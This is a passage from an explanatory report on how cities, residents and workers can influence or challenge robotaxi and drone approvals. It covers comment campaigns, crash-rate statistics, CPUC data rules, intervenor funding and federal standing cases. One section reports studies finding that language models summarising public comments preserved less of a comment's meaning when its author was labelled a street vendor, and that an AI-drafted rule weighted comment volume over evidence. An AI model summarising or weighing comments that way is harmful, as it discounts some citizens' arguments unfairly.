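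Elliott is probably right about where the big choices are made. A third party that first appears in the comment period is unlikely to reverse the direction of a rule, but it has a fair chance of changing a definition, a deadline or a reporting duty. Comments can also change how agencies explain their rules. Judge-Lord's *Conclusion* reports that agencies were much more likely to discuss environmental justice, meaning how a policy affects disadvantaged communities, after commenters raised it. Judge-Lord notes that courts more often uphold policies that drew a lot of participation, which may be one reason agencies respond this way. If so, objectors may sometimes help an agency defend the rule they oppose.

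### Comments that AI writes and AI reads

In June 2026, Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* quoted a Bloomberg report that energy projects and environmental rules were drawing large numbers of comments, often written with the help of automation and AI. Some agencies were considering ways to screen out AI-generated comments. A crude filter would also remove comments from residents who had used a chatbot to edit a real complaint.

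In an experiment reported in *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had participants draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and the resulting comments were rated higher for quality. But the model did not improve people's understanding of the policy, which depended mostly on their education. A resident could therefore send the agency a well-written comment asking for something the proposal doesn't cover, and the agency could set it aside as out of scope.

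AI also makes the usual method of identifying comment campaigns less reliable. Judge-Lord classified comments as part of a campaign when they shared a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others. An organization that had a language model write a new letter for each supporter would avoid detection by this method. It probably wouldn't gain much influence with the agency, though, because officials would still have only one argument to answer.

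Agencies also use AI, and by 2025 at least ten were analyzing comments with language models, according to *When "Government-Approved" LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*. The Justice Department's tool, Docketscope, groups comments by topic and picks out the arguments the law requires an agency to consider. The Energy Department's PermitAI extracts points from comments on environmental reviews, the kind of review the FAA conducts for drone delivery.

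Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, tested whether language models' summaries of public comments depend on who wrote the comment. They attached different names and occupations to 182 real comments and had eight models produce more than 106,000 summaries. Summaries kept less of a comment's original meaning when it was attributed to a "street vendor" rather than a "financial analyst". Race had no consistent effect, gender had none, and spelling and grammar errors had little effect.

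Kim and colleagues tested the underlying models because outsiders can't access the agencies' own tools, which may behave differently. As a precaution, commenters could still leave out a job title that is irrelevant to their argument. This is hard for taxi drivers who object to robotaxis, because their job is relevant to their objection.

Some critics worry that officials will read only the summaries. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, published an argument that an agency could meet its procedural duties with AI and still defeat their purpose. AEI's *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* describes a different problem, found in an early experiment that compared a real Transportation Department rule with a version drafted by an AI model. The model gave too much weight to how many commenters held a view and too little to their evidence. Newer models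 may do better, but an agency that relied on such drafts would give form letters an influence that the studies of human officials don't find.

### What to expect from a comment

A city should do better than the average nonbusiness commenter if it asks for a precise edit and supplies evidence that companies and federal officials lack, such as fire dispatch records. The highest-scoring comment in the Dodd-Frank study, from a law firm working for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others, included a marked-up copy of the proposed rule, and the SEC adopted several of its edits. A city attorney can also submit a marked-up copy. Judging by Dwidar's results, a joint comment with a transit agency, a firefighters' union and a disability group would probably carry more weight than four separate letters.

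A demand for a local veto is much less likely to succeed. It opposes the direction of the rule, and agencies do most of the drafting before the public can comment. A city that wants a change this large needs to talk to the agency before the proposal comes out, or go to the legislature. In California, it can also keep talking to CPUC commissioners during a rulemaking, so a study of public comments there would miss even more private contact than the federal studies do.

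A residents' group needs one person who will read the whole proposal and find a mistake or a gap, and it has little reason to recruit hundreds of members before it writes. Occupy the SEC, an advocacy group, wrote another of the top-scoring Dodd-Frank comments. It noticed that a limit on banks' investments didn't cover the investments of their top employees, and the SEC extended the rule to them. Such cases are probably rare, and groups without an expert may do better by giving their evidence to the city to include in its own comment.

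If a form-letter campaign is the only pressure on an agency, the agency will probably respond to the letters without changing its plans. Form letters make more sense for pressuring elected officials or for defending a proposal that companies want to weaken, such as the DMV's 2025 draft.

These predictions are less reliable when the decision is a single permit. An agency writing a rule can accept one sentence from a commenter and reject the rest, but the CPUC's completeness check gives outsiders little text to improve. Protesters also lack the strongest predictor of success, because they almost always oppose what the company has proposed. The CPUC approved all six requests, which is consistent with this, but six is too few to test it.

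The closest large study of individual approvals concerns building projects. Alexander Sahn analyzed 40,000 comments made at the San Francisco Planning Commission, according to *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024) by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing and has an interest in the result. Carpenter and colleagues also cite the study, as evidence that commenters at such hearings are unrepresentative of the public, including in homeownership, and still sway the commissioners.

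Planning commissioners hear speakers in person and have wide discretion, unlike the staff who approved Waymo's San Diego service. Sahn's result is more relevant to the CPUC's public vote in August 2023 than to that approval. Studies of consumer advocates at utility commissions are a better guide to the CPUC's formal cases.

The federal findings apply best to NHTSA's exemptions, because the agency can respond to a request for a specific condition by adding it to the exemption. But NHTSA also discusses terms privately with the applicant, and the studies can't measure that kind of contact.

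## Gathering evidence and paying for expertise

Comments are more effective when they give the agency facts it lacks. In a robotaxi dispute, the company holds most of those facts, because it knows how far its cars have driven, where they stopped and why. The city's records mostly cover problems that someone reported.

### Who holds what

| Evidence | Who holds it | How an outsider gets it | Main weakness |
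|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | The company | Reports to the DMV and CPUC; company publications | The same miles may appear in both agencies' reports |
| Crashes | The company, which reports them to NHTSA and the DMV | Both agencies' websites | The company writes the account |
| Stops in traffic | The company, which has reported them to the CPUC since 2025 | Quarterly reports | The company may claim confidentiality |
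| Blocked fire engines and emergency scenes | Fire and police departments | Directly, for a city; by public records request, for a resident | Crews report only some incidents |
| Transit delays | The transit agency | The same | The log may not name a robotaxi as the cause |
| Complaints | 911 dispatchers, city departments, companies | City logs; company reports to the CPUC | Many people never complain |

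San Francisco built the fullest local record. According to SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work by August 2023, and the city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds in about a year. The city admitted that its analysis depended on "happenstance reports" from the public and its own staff.

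Three days before the commissioners voted on Waymo's driverless deployment permit, the companies disclosed their fleet sizes for the first time. Waymo also said it had sent staff to retrieve a stopped car 58 times, taking 10 minutes on average. That count left out cars it had moved remotely, and Waymo did not explain when it began timing each retrieval.

The commission called the city's incident reports "anecdotes" and wanted systematic data, which the city couldn't have supplied by itself. The city had already told the commission that it couldn't tell whether Waymo drew fewer complaints than Cruise because it drove better or because it drove less. In June 2025, the county transportation authority was still telling the DMV that assessing safety requires the rate of events as well as the number (SFCTA, 2025).

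A transit agency can decide what to log before the first robotaxi arrives. For each blocked trolley or bus, it should record the robotaxi's plate number, the exact location, the start and end times, and the number of vehicles and riders delayed. It can then check its log against the company's reports. San Francisco's records still had gaps after years of practice. In February 2026, SFMTA told the commission that the city could not fully determine from its records how the robotaxis that stalled in the December 2025 power outage had affected emergency response. The judge had to ask Waymo how many cars had stopped and for how long.

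### San Francisco's crash-rate estimate

In May 2023 the CPUC's draft approval credited Waymo with a good safety record. San Francisco objected that the commission had no method for telling a good record from a poor one, and offered its own calculation, which the SFCTA had made from public data for June to November 2022:

1. Waymo reported 798,461 miles under its DMV permits and 1,124,364 under its CPUC permits, or 1,922,825 in all.
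2. NHTSA's data showed two crashes with injuries in that period while the automated system was engaged.
3. Two divided by 1,922,825, times 100 million, is 104 per 100 million miles.
4. The national average in 2021 was 80 injuries per 100 million miles, so Waymo's rate was 1.3 times as high.

SFMTA and the other city bodies called this preliminary and urged the commission to get expert help. They also pointed out that the figure might be too favorable to Waymo. Some miles might appear in both agencies' totals, and the city counted crashes, while the national figure counts injured people, and one crash can injure several.

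The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) rejected the estimate because it extrapolated from fewer than 2 million miles to 100 million and compared the result with a national average without adjusting for road type or for urban and rural driving, which introduced too much error. The commission also published Waymo's accounts of the two crashes. In June 2022, a driver swerved around a merging Waymo and later claimed to have been injured in contact with a pickup truck, but nothing hit the Waymo. In July, a car hit a Waymo from behind at a red arrow and drove away, and Waymo's test driver reported back pain. Neither Waymo was driverless, since both had a test driver aboard.

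San Francisco challenged Waymo's robotaxi expansion permit in court. On January 14, 2025, a state appeals court upheld the permit and criticized the city's "extrapolated number" for relying on limited data and lacking adjustments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025).

### What two crashes can show

Scaling up to 100 million miles only changes the units, but the resulting figure of 104 doesn't show that the count of two could easily have been zero or five by chance.

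A confidence interval puts the luck back in. The usual method treats crashes as independent random events and asks which long-run averages could plausibly have produced the count. With an average of 0.24 crashes per 1.92 million miles, two or more would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time. With an average of 7.2, two or fewer would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 0.24 to 7.2 crashes. Dividing by the miles gives

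$$\frac{0.24}{1.92\text{ million}} \approx 13 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{7.2}{1.92\text{ million}} \approx 376 \quad\text{per 100 million miles.}$$

The data are consistent with Waymo's vehicles being anywhere from six times safer than the national average to almost five times more dangerous. Whether to count the June 2022 crash, which involved no contact with the Waymo, is a judgment call, and excluding it reverses the finding by lowering the rate to 52, well below average.

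If Waymo's true rate was 104, the city would have needed about 64 injury crashes to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was above 80. That many crashes would take about 62 million miles of driving, 32 times the mileage the city had.

The commission's evidence was no stronger. It had relied on the fact that no driverless Waymo had been in an injury crash in California. But Waymo drove only about 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022, according to company figures reported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The national average is one injury every 1.25 million miles. The commission's data ran into March 2023, so the true mileage was higher, but a clean record over even several times that distance is very weak evidence of safety.

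The court held the two sides to different standards. According to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, it asked only whether a reasonable person could have reached the commission's conclusion, and having only a few minor incidents was enough to support the finding of a "good safety record." A challenger should probably argue that the data are too limited to support any finding, without offering a rival estimate that the agency can attack.

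### What larger studies find now

Data from more miles has since made the evidence much clearer, at least for Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analyzed 7.14 million driverless miles through October 2023. They found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

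That works out to about three crashes, hardly more than San Francisco had. But human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The interval around Waymo's rate is roughly 0.1 to 1.2 per million, well below the human rate of 2.80. So a small count can support a conclusion if the difference is large enough.

The choice of benchmark can also reverse the result. The human rate of 2.80 per million miles is 280 per 100 million, three and a half times the national average that San Francisco used. Against 280, the city's own figure of 104 would have made Waymo look 63 percent safer than people. The two benchmarks measure different things, so neither comparison is fully reliable. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* notes that human drivers don't report every crash, and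 researchers have to estimate the missing ones.

Waymo now reports 544 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 120 crashes instead of about 660. Chance could move a count of 120 by about 20 percent either way, so the reduction is around 78 to 85 percent if the benchmark is right. Waymo also reports 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, based on about three crashes when 38 were expected.

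Insurance records support the same conclusion. NBC Bay Area reported that a study of 25.3 million miles driven through July 2024 found two bodily injury claims and about 90 percent fewer claims overall.

The transport writer David Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the safety case is unproven. It is fair to object that Waymo wrote the main studies, but the insurance data make it unlikely that a favorable benchmark explains the whole effect. The results also don't carry over to other companies. IIHS notes that these companies publish little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to.

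A protest claiming that Waymos injure more people than human drivers do is now very likely to fail. But cities have complained most often about blocked fire engines, trolleys and construction sites, and injury rates don't settle those complaints. For example, a car that stops on the tracks can delay thousands of riders without injuring anyone.

### The 2024 reporting rules

The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), D.24-11-002, addresses those complaints. The commission adopted it on November 7, 2024, more than 17 months after the assigned commissioner opened the question, citing cars that blocked traffic, transit and emergency crews.

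The decision defines a stoppage event as a car operating under a CPUC permit stopping, being unable to proceed without outside help, including help from a remote operator, and staying stopped for a set time. For a stop of two minutes or more, the company must report the time, the exact location, how the stop ended, and whether the car blocked, for example, a bus lane, a fire station or a train's path. For stops of 30 seconds or more, it reports fleet totals.

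| Issue | San Francisco wanted | Companies wanted | CPUC adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which stops | Every call for remote help | Only cars that staff had to retrieve | Stops needing any outside help, above the time limits |
| Frequency | Monthly | Quarterly at most | Quarterly |
| Start | At once or within 90 days, plus past stops | Later; Waymo and Zoox asked for at least 180 days | January 2025, in full from April; no past stops |
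| Pilot services | Fuller reports | No expansion | Fuller reports above 300 trips a quarter |
| Crashes | Extra details, such as speed before impact | Copies of reports to NHTSA | Unredacted copies of reports to NHTSA |
| Confidentiality | A list settled in advance | The existing case-by-case process | The existing process |

The city did fairly well on what companies must report but poorly on when they must report it and to whom. On the outcome scale this counts as "conditions added," and the conditions bind every company. It doesn't clearly count as "information released," because the commission may keep some of the data from the public.

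The rules also closed a gap in crash reporting. The DMV had required a detailed crash form from companies that were testing, but only a general form with no narrative from companies that had moved to deployment.

No member of the public commented on these rules. Outsiders can still influence them, because the commission let its staff add or remove reporting fields without a new decision. A transit agency could write to staff and ask for a field on the number of trains delayed.

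A company's reports are reliable only if the company is candid. In June 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the maximum penalty of $112,500 for failing to give the CPUC prompt and complete information about a serious crash, according to Shepardson at Reuters.

### Trade secrets and ride data

Companies can ask a regulator to withhold data as a trade secret or to protect privacy, and regulators have sometimes helped them. The Los Angeles Times reported that in 2021, after someone requested Waymo crash data under the public records law, the DMV invited the company to seek an injunction to block release of the full reports.

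At the CPUC, a company claims confidentiality under General Order 66-D when it files. Reports from the pilot programs are fully public, but Cruise and Waymo claimed confidentiality for some of their paid-service data on trips, incidents, complaints and charging. When San Francisco objected in 2023, the commission said it would address the claims later. In 2024 it postponed them again because companies had not yet had a chance to make claims about the new categories of data.

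San Francisco's taxi workers argued that much of this data should be public because a robotaxi has no driver whose privacy needs protecting. That argument seems right for license plates and the places where cars stall, but it is weaker for trips, since an exact pickup point and time can identify the passenger.

Uber and Lyft's case suggests how long such a dispute can last. A CPUC judge ruled in 2020 that the companies had to disclose trips by census block, a small area often the size of a city block. The commission upheld that ruling in 2022. It ordered the release of the companies' 2014 to 2019 reports only in December 2023, and it let them withhold every location field more precise than a zip code.

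A draft decision in July 2025 kept the zip code limit for later years. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco County Transportation Authority* (2025) called this an apparent error that contradicted the commission's own reasoning. San Francisco has only 32 zip codes, the largest covering nearly five square miles, so zip code data can't show which streets the cars are on. At least 19 Bay Area zip codes cross county lines, which makes it hard even to count trips by county.

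A challenger with 20 days to file a protest will almost never get company data in time by disputing confidentiality. It is better to request the data well before the company files any application, and to ask for specific fields that do not identify passengers, such as the time and place of stops near rail lines.

### Who pays for outside experts

Working with such data takes a statistician and usually a lawyer. Utility regulation has two ways of paying for them. Many states fund an official consumer advocate. California's is the Public Advocates Office, which is part of the CPUC and represents utility customers. Some states also repay outside groups for taking part, a practice called intervenor compensation.

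California's program is in sections 1801 to 1812 of the Public Utilities Code. A group must show that it represents customers and that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship. It files a notice of intent within 30 days of the prehearing conference, does the work at its own expense, and claims its costs within 60 days of the final decision. The commission grants an award only for a "substantial contribution," meaning that the commission adopted at least some of the group's arguments or recommendations. It can cut hours or rates it finds excessive. The utility then pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

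The law gives the commission 75 days to rule on a claim, but the California State Auditor found in 2013 that it often missed that deadline. Including the time the case itself takes, a group may wait years for its money, and a group that loses on every point gets nothing.

Robotaxi cases appear to fall outside the program. The law covers formal proceedings involving electric, gas, water and telephone utilities, and it defines a customer in similar terms. A taxi workers' group or a residents' association would have trouble meeting either requirement. An advice letter protest has the further problem that it is not a formal proceeding.

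The law also excludes local governments, except a city or county that intervenes to protect its residents after utility infrastructure has caused a catastrophe, such as a wildfire. San Diego's transit agency could not have used the law against Waymo.

### Do funded advocates change outcomes?

The best-known evidence on consumer advocates comes from electricity regulation. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) compared state commissions' rate decisions with and without an official consumer advocate. Commissions in states with an advocate tended to allow utilities lower profits and set rates more favorable to households. States that create an advocate may already have commissions inclined to protect consumers, so the comparison can't fully separate the advocate's effect from that of state politics.

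The finding is about official advocates, who appear in case after case and can demand a utility's internal records. It is weaker evidence about groups that seek repayment for a single case. Programs that repay such groups are also less common. A 2021 survey by the state commissions' national association, *State Approaches to Intervenor Compensation*, found that more than a dozen states had laws allowing these payments but only some used them actively.

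Outside experts are also unusually useful in electricity rate cases. A commission has to set a specific rate, and an expert who shows that a utility's costs are inflated can get it lowered slightly. Staff reviewing a robotaxi permit only check whether the safety plan covers the required topics. Paying San Diego's transit agency for an excellent study of trolley delays would not have changed what they check.

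Funding would help more in the rulemaking, where the commission can still change the test, and in disputes over confidential data, which take years and companies can afford to prolong. The legislature would have to extend the program to passenger carriers and replace its customer test, since the people who object to robotaxis are often not riders. It would also have to decide who pays. A utility can pass the cost on to its customers, who have no other supplier. A robotaxi company competes with Uber and taxis, so a large award could burden a small entrant far more than Waymo. A fee based on miles driven would partly solve this problem.

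In 2023, San Francisco asked the commission to hire its own expert to analyze crashes. That would be simpler because it needs no new rule about who counts as a customer, and the analyst could see the confidential data. But the commission would choose the expert and the question, so cities would still need their own analyst to check the answer. Several cities could share one, much as the San Francisco agencies already file jointly.

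## Standing: who may go to court

Anyone who challenges an approval in federal court must first show standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies," and judges must check it even when neither side raises it. Injury statistics can decide whether a challenger has standing. If the challenger lacks it, the court does not decide whether the approval was lawful.

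Federal standing rules apply to suits over NHTSA and FAA decisions. Challenges to CPUC and DMV permits normally go to California state courts, which have looser standing rules.

### The three requirements

Courts usually start from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A wildlife group had sued over a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting on endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two of its members swore that they had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the animals' habitats and hoped to return. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, partly because neither had definite plans to go. It set out what a plaintiff must show:

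1. **Injury:** a harm that is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has either happened or is imminent.
2. **Causation:** the government's action caused the harm or probably will.
3. **Redress:** a ruling for the plaintiff would probably prevent the harm or make up for it.

The plaintiff has to supply evidence of standing, usually in sworn statements. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, requires this evidence with the opening brief unless the harm is obvious. When deciding standing, the court assumes that the plaintiff is right about the law.

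A company challenging the denial of its own application can easily show standing. Third parties have more trouble because they object to how the government regulates someone else, and they must show that the regulated party will respond in a way that hurts them.

### Harms that have not happened yet

In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged Forest Service rules that exempted small timber sales from public notice and comment. The government conceded that one member had standing because he regularly visited a site where the service planned a sale, but the parties then settled the dispute over that site. Another member had visited many national forests and expected to visit more, but he couldn't name a planned sale that would affect him. Five justices required the groups to identify a particular member who would be harmed. The dissenters thought it was enough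 that the Sierra Club alone had more than 700,000 members, some of whom would almost certainly come across a sale. Under the majority's rule, a drivers' union planning to sue should get one named driver's sworn statement before it pays for an estimate of the losses to all its members.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) bears most directly on approvals. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued the FDA for loosening its restrictions on the drug mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe it but argued that they would have to treat patients with complications. All nine justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The doctors had not shown that the changes sent them more patients, and the link would have been too remote anyway. By the same reasoning, the Court wrote, an emergency room doctor can't challenge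 a higher speed limit on the ground that it may bring in more crash victims.

The associations also pointed to the money they had spent studying the drug and campaigning against it, but the Court said that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing." A safety group doesn't gain the right to sue by paying for a study of robotaxi crashes.

The opinion is more encouraging for third parties who lose money or property value, and they often have the best chance of establishing standing. The Court noted that when an agency regulates a business too lightly, it may injure the business's competitors, suppliers or customers, and that regulating one property may lower the value of the one next door.

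Two decisions in 2026 went against objectors. In July a three-judge panel dismissed environmental groups' challenge to a liquefied natural gas export terminal off Louisiana because they had not shown that the federal authorization harmed them (Farah, 2026, *Green groups lack standing to challenge deepwater LNG port, court says*). On August 31 the Supreme Court ruled in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), a case about the new White House ballroom. The Trust relied on one member, an expert in historic architecture who expected to visit the neighborhood about once a month and found the design distasteful. Five justices thought she probably lacked standing, because distaste is not a concrete injury and expertise doesn't make it one. The ruling only put a lower court's order on hold, and Roberts (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Ballroom Non-Decision*, argued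 that it made the law less clear.

A resident who just dislikes seeing driverless cars would lose under that ruling. Drone noise is a harder case. The majority distinguished an earlier suit by people who had stopped swimming and fishing in a polluted river, and someone who can no longer sleep or sit in the garden under a delivery route seems closer to those people than to the architecture expert. That argument might still fail, though, because the Court split 5–4.

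### The tire-pressure case

The best guide to standing in a road safety suit is a consumer group's challenge to a federal rule on tire-pressure warnings. Congress ordered a warning system for underinflated tires in 2000, after a series of fatal blowouts. NHTSA's 2005 rule required a dashboard light to come on within 20 minutes once a tire fell 25 percent below the recommended pressure. The group, Public Citizen, had 130,000 members and wanted a stricter rule. In 2003 it had persuaded a federal appeals court in New York to strike down NHTSA's first version, but its challenge to the 2005 rule went to the D.C. Circuit.

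The carmakers' association, which had joined the case to defend the rule, disputed the group's standing, although NHTSA did not. A robotaxi company would presumably dispute standing too.

In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 2007), Public Citizen argued that the weaker rule would leave several hundred more Americans injured each year, some of them its members. It didn't claim that any member had already been in a crash that a better rule would have prevented. Judge Brett Kavanaugh agreed that a car crash is a concrete and personal harm, however many people suffer one. But nobody could say who would be hurt or when, and adding together the risks to 130,000 members didn't help, because each member's risk was still remote.

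Earlier D.C. Circuit decisions had accepted some claims about increased risk, so the court allowed the group to try again under a two-part test. The group had to show that the agency's action substantially increased a member's risk of harm and that the member's total risk, including the increase, was substantial. The court set no numerical threshold but said it would apply the test very strictly.

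Public Citizen hired a statistician. On the 25 percent trigger, his estimate was that NHTSA's choice raised each member's yearly risk of death by between 0.21 and 1.2 in a million, compared with a trigger set at the lowest pressure that can safely carry a fully loaded car. For the whole membership that comes to

$$130{,}000 \times \frac{0.21}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.03 \quad\text{to}\quad 130{,}000 \times \frac{1.2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.16 \quad\text{deaths a year,}$$

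or one death every 6 to 37 years. The lifetime figures were 1.2 to 8.3 in 100,000, which implies that between two and eleven current members would eventually die because of the rule.

In 2006 the same court let an environmental group sue over a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000. Public Citizen's lowest estimate was higher, about 1 in 83,000, and it concerned deaths.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the group lost because the judges did not trust its calculations:

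- Its tire-failure data included recalled tires, which usually fail because of defects rather than low pressure.
- It counted the 58 percent of cars in which its preferred trigger would give an earlier warning and ignored the 39 percent in which the warning would come later.
- To estimate the harm from the 20-minute delay, it used the share of commutes shorter than 20 minutes. People with short commutes also take longer trips, on which the light would come on.
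- It had told NHTSA that it would accept either monitors that worked with all replacement tires or a published list of compatible tires. It estimated the benefit only of the first.

The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the rule was lawful. These errors were all avoidable, so a more careful group might have done better. But the judges also wrote that they would have rejected the whole approach if they had been following only Supreme Court precedent. The D.C. Circuit still applied its test in 2015, when it denied standing to consumers who feared that new poultry inspection rules would make them ill.

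### Three plaintiffs against one exemption

Suppose Zoox is charging for rides in Las Vegas in vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, and a pedestrian, a taxi driver and a fire department there each ask a federal court to set aside the exemption that NHTSA gave the company in 2026.

#### The pedestrian

Motor vehicles kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year in a country of about 340 million people, an average risk of about 20 in a million. If, pessimistically, Zoox's vehicles made up 5 percent of the city's traffic and killed pedestrians at twice the rate of the cars they replaced, a pedestrian's risk would rise by 5 percent, or about one in a million a year.

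That falls within Public Citizen's range, and a court that applies a very strict test would probably deny standing. The pedestrian would also have to prove that Zoox's vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers. There is little public mileage data from Zoox, and the evidence on Waymo suggests that its vehicles are safer than human drivers.

A pedestrian hit by a Zoox could sue the company for damages, but to have the exemption set aside, they would need to show that another injury was likely. A wheelchair user whose daily crossing is repeatedly blocked by stopped Zoox vehicles would have a better case for standing, because that harm, though smaller, keeps happening to the same person.

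#### The taxi driver

Lost fares are a familiar kind of injury, and the Supreme Court lists competitors among the third parties who may be able to sue. *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*, decided June 20, 2025, also helps. Fuel producers had challenged the EPA's approval of California emissions rules that bind carmakers. According to Skadden's *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025), the D.C. Circuit had dismissed the case because the producers had not shown that carmakers would build more gasoline cars without the rules. The Supreme Court reversed. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Diamond Alternative Energy Summary* (2025) explains that the Court ruled only on standing.

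The driver could similarly argue that without the exemption, Zoox would have to take its vehicles off the road and some of its riders would take taxis. Trip records from before and after Zoox started charging would support this. Zoox might reply that Waymo or Uber would get those riders instead, but the driver needs to recover only some of the fares.

The driver can show an imminent injury but must also meet a separate requirement. A plaintiff's interest must arguably be one that the statute protects or regulates, and the federal vehicle safety law protects people from crashes, not taxi drivers from competition. The D.C. Circuit has refused to hear challenges from companies that wanted stricter environmental rules because the rules would bring them business. Courts apply the requirement leniently, so the driver might meet it. The pedestrian has the interest that Congress meant to protect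 but can't show an imminent injury.

#### The fire department

The department, or more likely the city on its behalf, should not base standing on the extra work that robotaxi crashes create. The mifepristone opinion uses firefighters as an example, saying they have no standing to challenge relaxed building codes on the ground that more fires will result.

A Zoox that blocks a fire engine interferes directly with the department's own vehicles and crews, so this is probably the strongest of the three cases. The city would need to show that this had happened repeatedly and would probably happen again, using dated incident reports like those San Francisco's firefighters wrote about Waymo and Cruise. It could also tie the problem to the exemption, since a firefighter can't climb into a car without a steering wheel and drive it out of the way. The case would be weak if the city sued before Zoox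 had started operating locally, unless it could show that the same thing kept happening in another city.

### Cities and states

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Rising seas were taking coastal land that Massachusetts owned, though no EPA rule alone could have stopped the rise. Five justices allowed the case to proceed, partly because states deserve "special solicitude" when they sue to protect their territory.

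The Court has since given this idea little weight. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states argued that federal immigration enforcement priorities would cost them money, but eight justices concluded that the states lacked standing. The majority warned that almost any federal policy has some indirect effect on state budgets. Three justices suggested that lower courts stop relying on special solicitude altogether. States also can't sue the federal government on behalf of their residents.

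Cities never had this special treatment and have to show an injury to their own property, budget or operations. In 1979 the Supreme Court let an Illinois village sue over racial steering by real estate agents because the practice threatened its tax base. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit heard a Cleveland suburb's challenge to the FAA's approval of a runway because the suburb claimed economic harm to itself, though it lost on the merits. A town near a drone depot could make a similar claim.

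A transit agency may have a stronger claim to standing than a state. If a robotaxi stops on San Diego's trolley tracks, the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) bears the delay and overtime costs directly, while a state would be arguing about indirect effects.

### When an agency skips a step

The requirements are easier to meet if an agency skipped a procedure the law requires, such as notice and comment or an environmental review. *Lujan* gives the example of someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam. That person can sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would have changed the decision, and even if the dam will take years to build.

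Losing the chance to comment is not enough by itself for standing. In *Summers*, groups challenged rules that cut out public comment, and they lost because they no longer had a member with a concrete interest in a particular timber sale. A neighbor whose home is beside a dam does have a concrete interest.

If the FAA approved a drone depot without any required review, the people next door would have a good case for standing. Standing would be harder to show in a challenge to the exemption rule that NHTSA changed in July 2026 before taking comments. A union would have to identify a member whom the change is likely to harm, perhaps a driver in a city where a company plans to use vehicles it had already built.

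### Commenting without becoming a party

The statute that governs appeals can keep even a plaintiff with an obvious stake out of court, as the Supreme Court's decision in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) shows.

In 2018 a company applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a license to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. A Texas state agency commented on the commission's draft environmental study, but the state never asked to intervene. Fasken, a local business that grazes cattle and operates oil and gas wells, asked to intervene, but the commission refused because Fasken had not shown a genuine dispute over a material issue. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. After the commission granted the license, Texas and Fasken sued in another appeals court and won.

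The Supreme Court reversed by 6 votes to 3 in June 2025. The Hobbs Act, which governs appeals from these licenses, allows only a "party aggrieved" to go to court. In a nuclear licensing case, that means the applicant or someone the commission has admitted as an intervenor. The majority compared commenters to people who file friend-of-the-court briefs. It also rejected the argument that challengers did not need party status because the commission had exceeded its powers, calling that claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass." The Court did not decide whether the license was lawful.

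The Court said that something less might be enough in rulemakings, and perhaps in less formal cases about one company. Other appeal statutes are worded differently, so the effect on driverless vehicles and drones varies.

| Decision | Who may seek review | Is commenting enough to be eligible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear license | A "party aggrieved" | No |
| Some federal truck safety orders, also under the Hobbs Act | A "party aggrieved" | Probably for a general rule; unclear for one company's exemption |
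| FAA order | A person with a "substantial interest" in it | Party status is not required, but the court normally considers only objections made to the FAA |
| NHTSA safety standard | A person "adversely affected" | Party status is not required |
| NHTSA exemption | Probably any person "aggrieved" | Party status is not required |
| CPUC decision | Mainly the parties | No |

Every federal challenge in the table also requires Article III standing. Two days after the nuclear ruling, the Court read "adversely affected" broadly in a tobacco case, letting retailers challenge the FDA's refusal to approve a manufacturer's product. That reading should help people challenge a NHTSA standard.

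The safest course is to apply for party status as soon as the agency opens the case, even if a comment would be enough to put the argument on the record. If the agency refuses, the applicant should appeal the refusal separately and as far as it can. Fasken stopped appealing after losing once and could not raise the issue again.

A city that writes to the CPUC only through the public comment tab is in much the same position as Texas. A city that files as a party or protests an advice letter should explain how the robotaxis affect the city itself, because a court may later want to see that.

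### Where state law is more open

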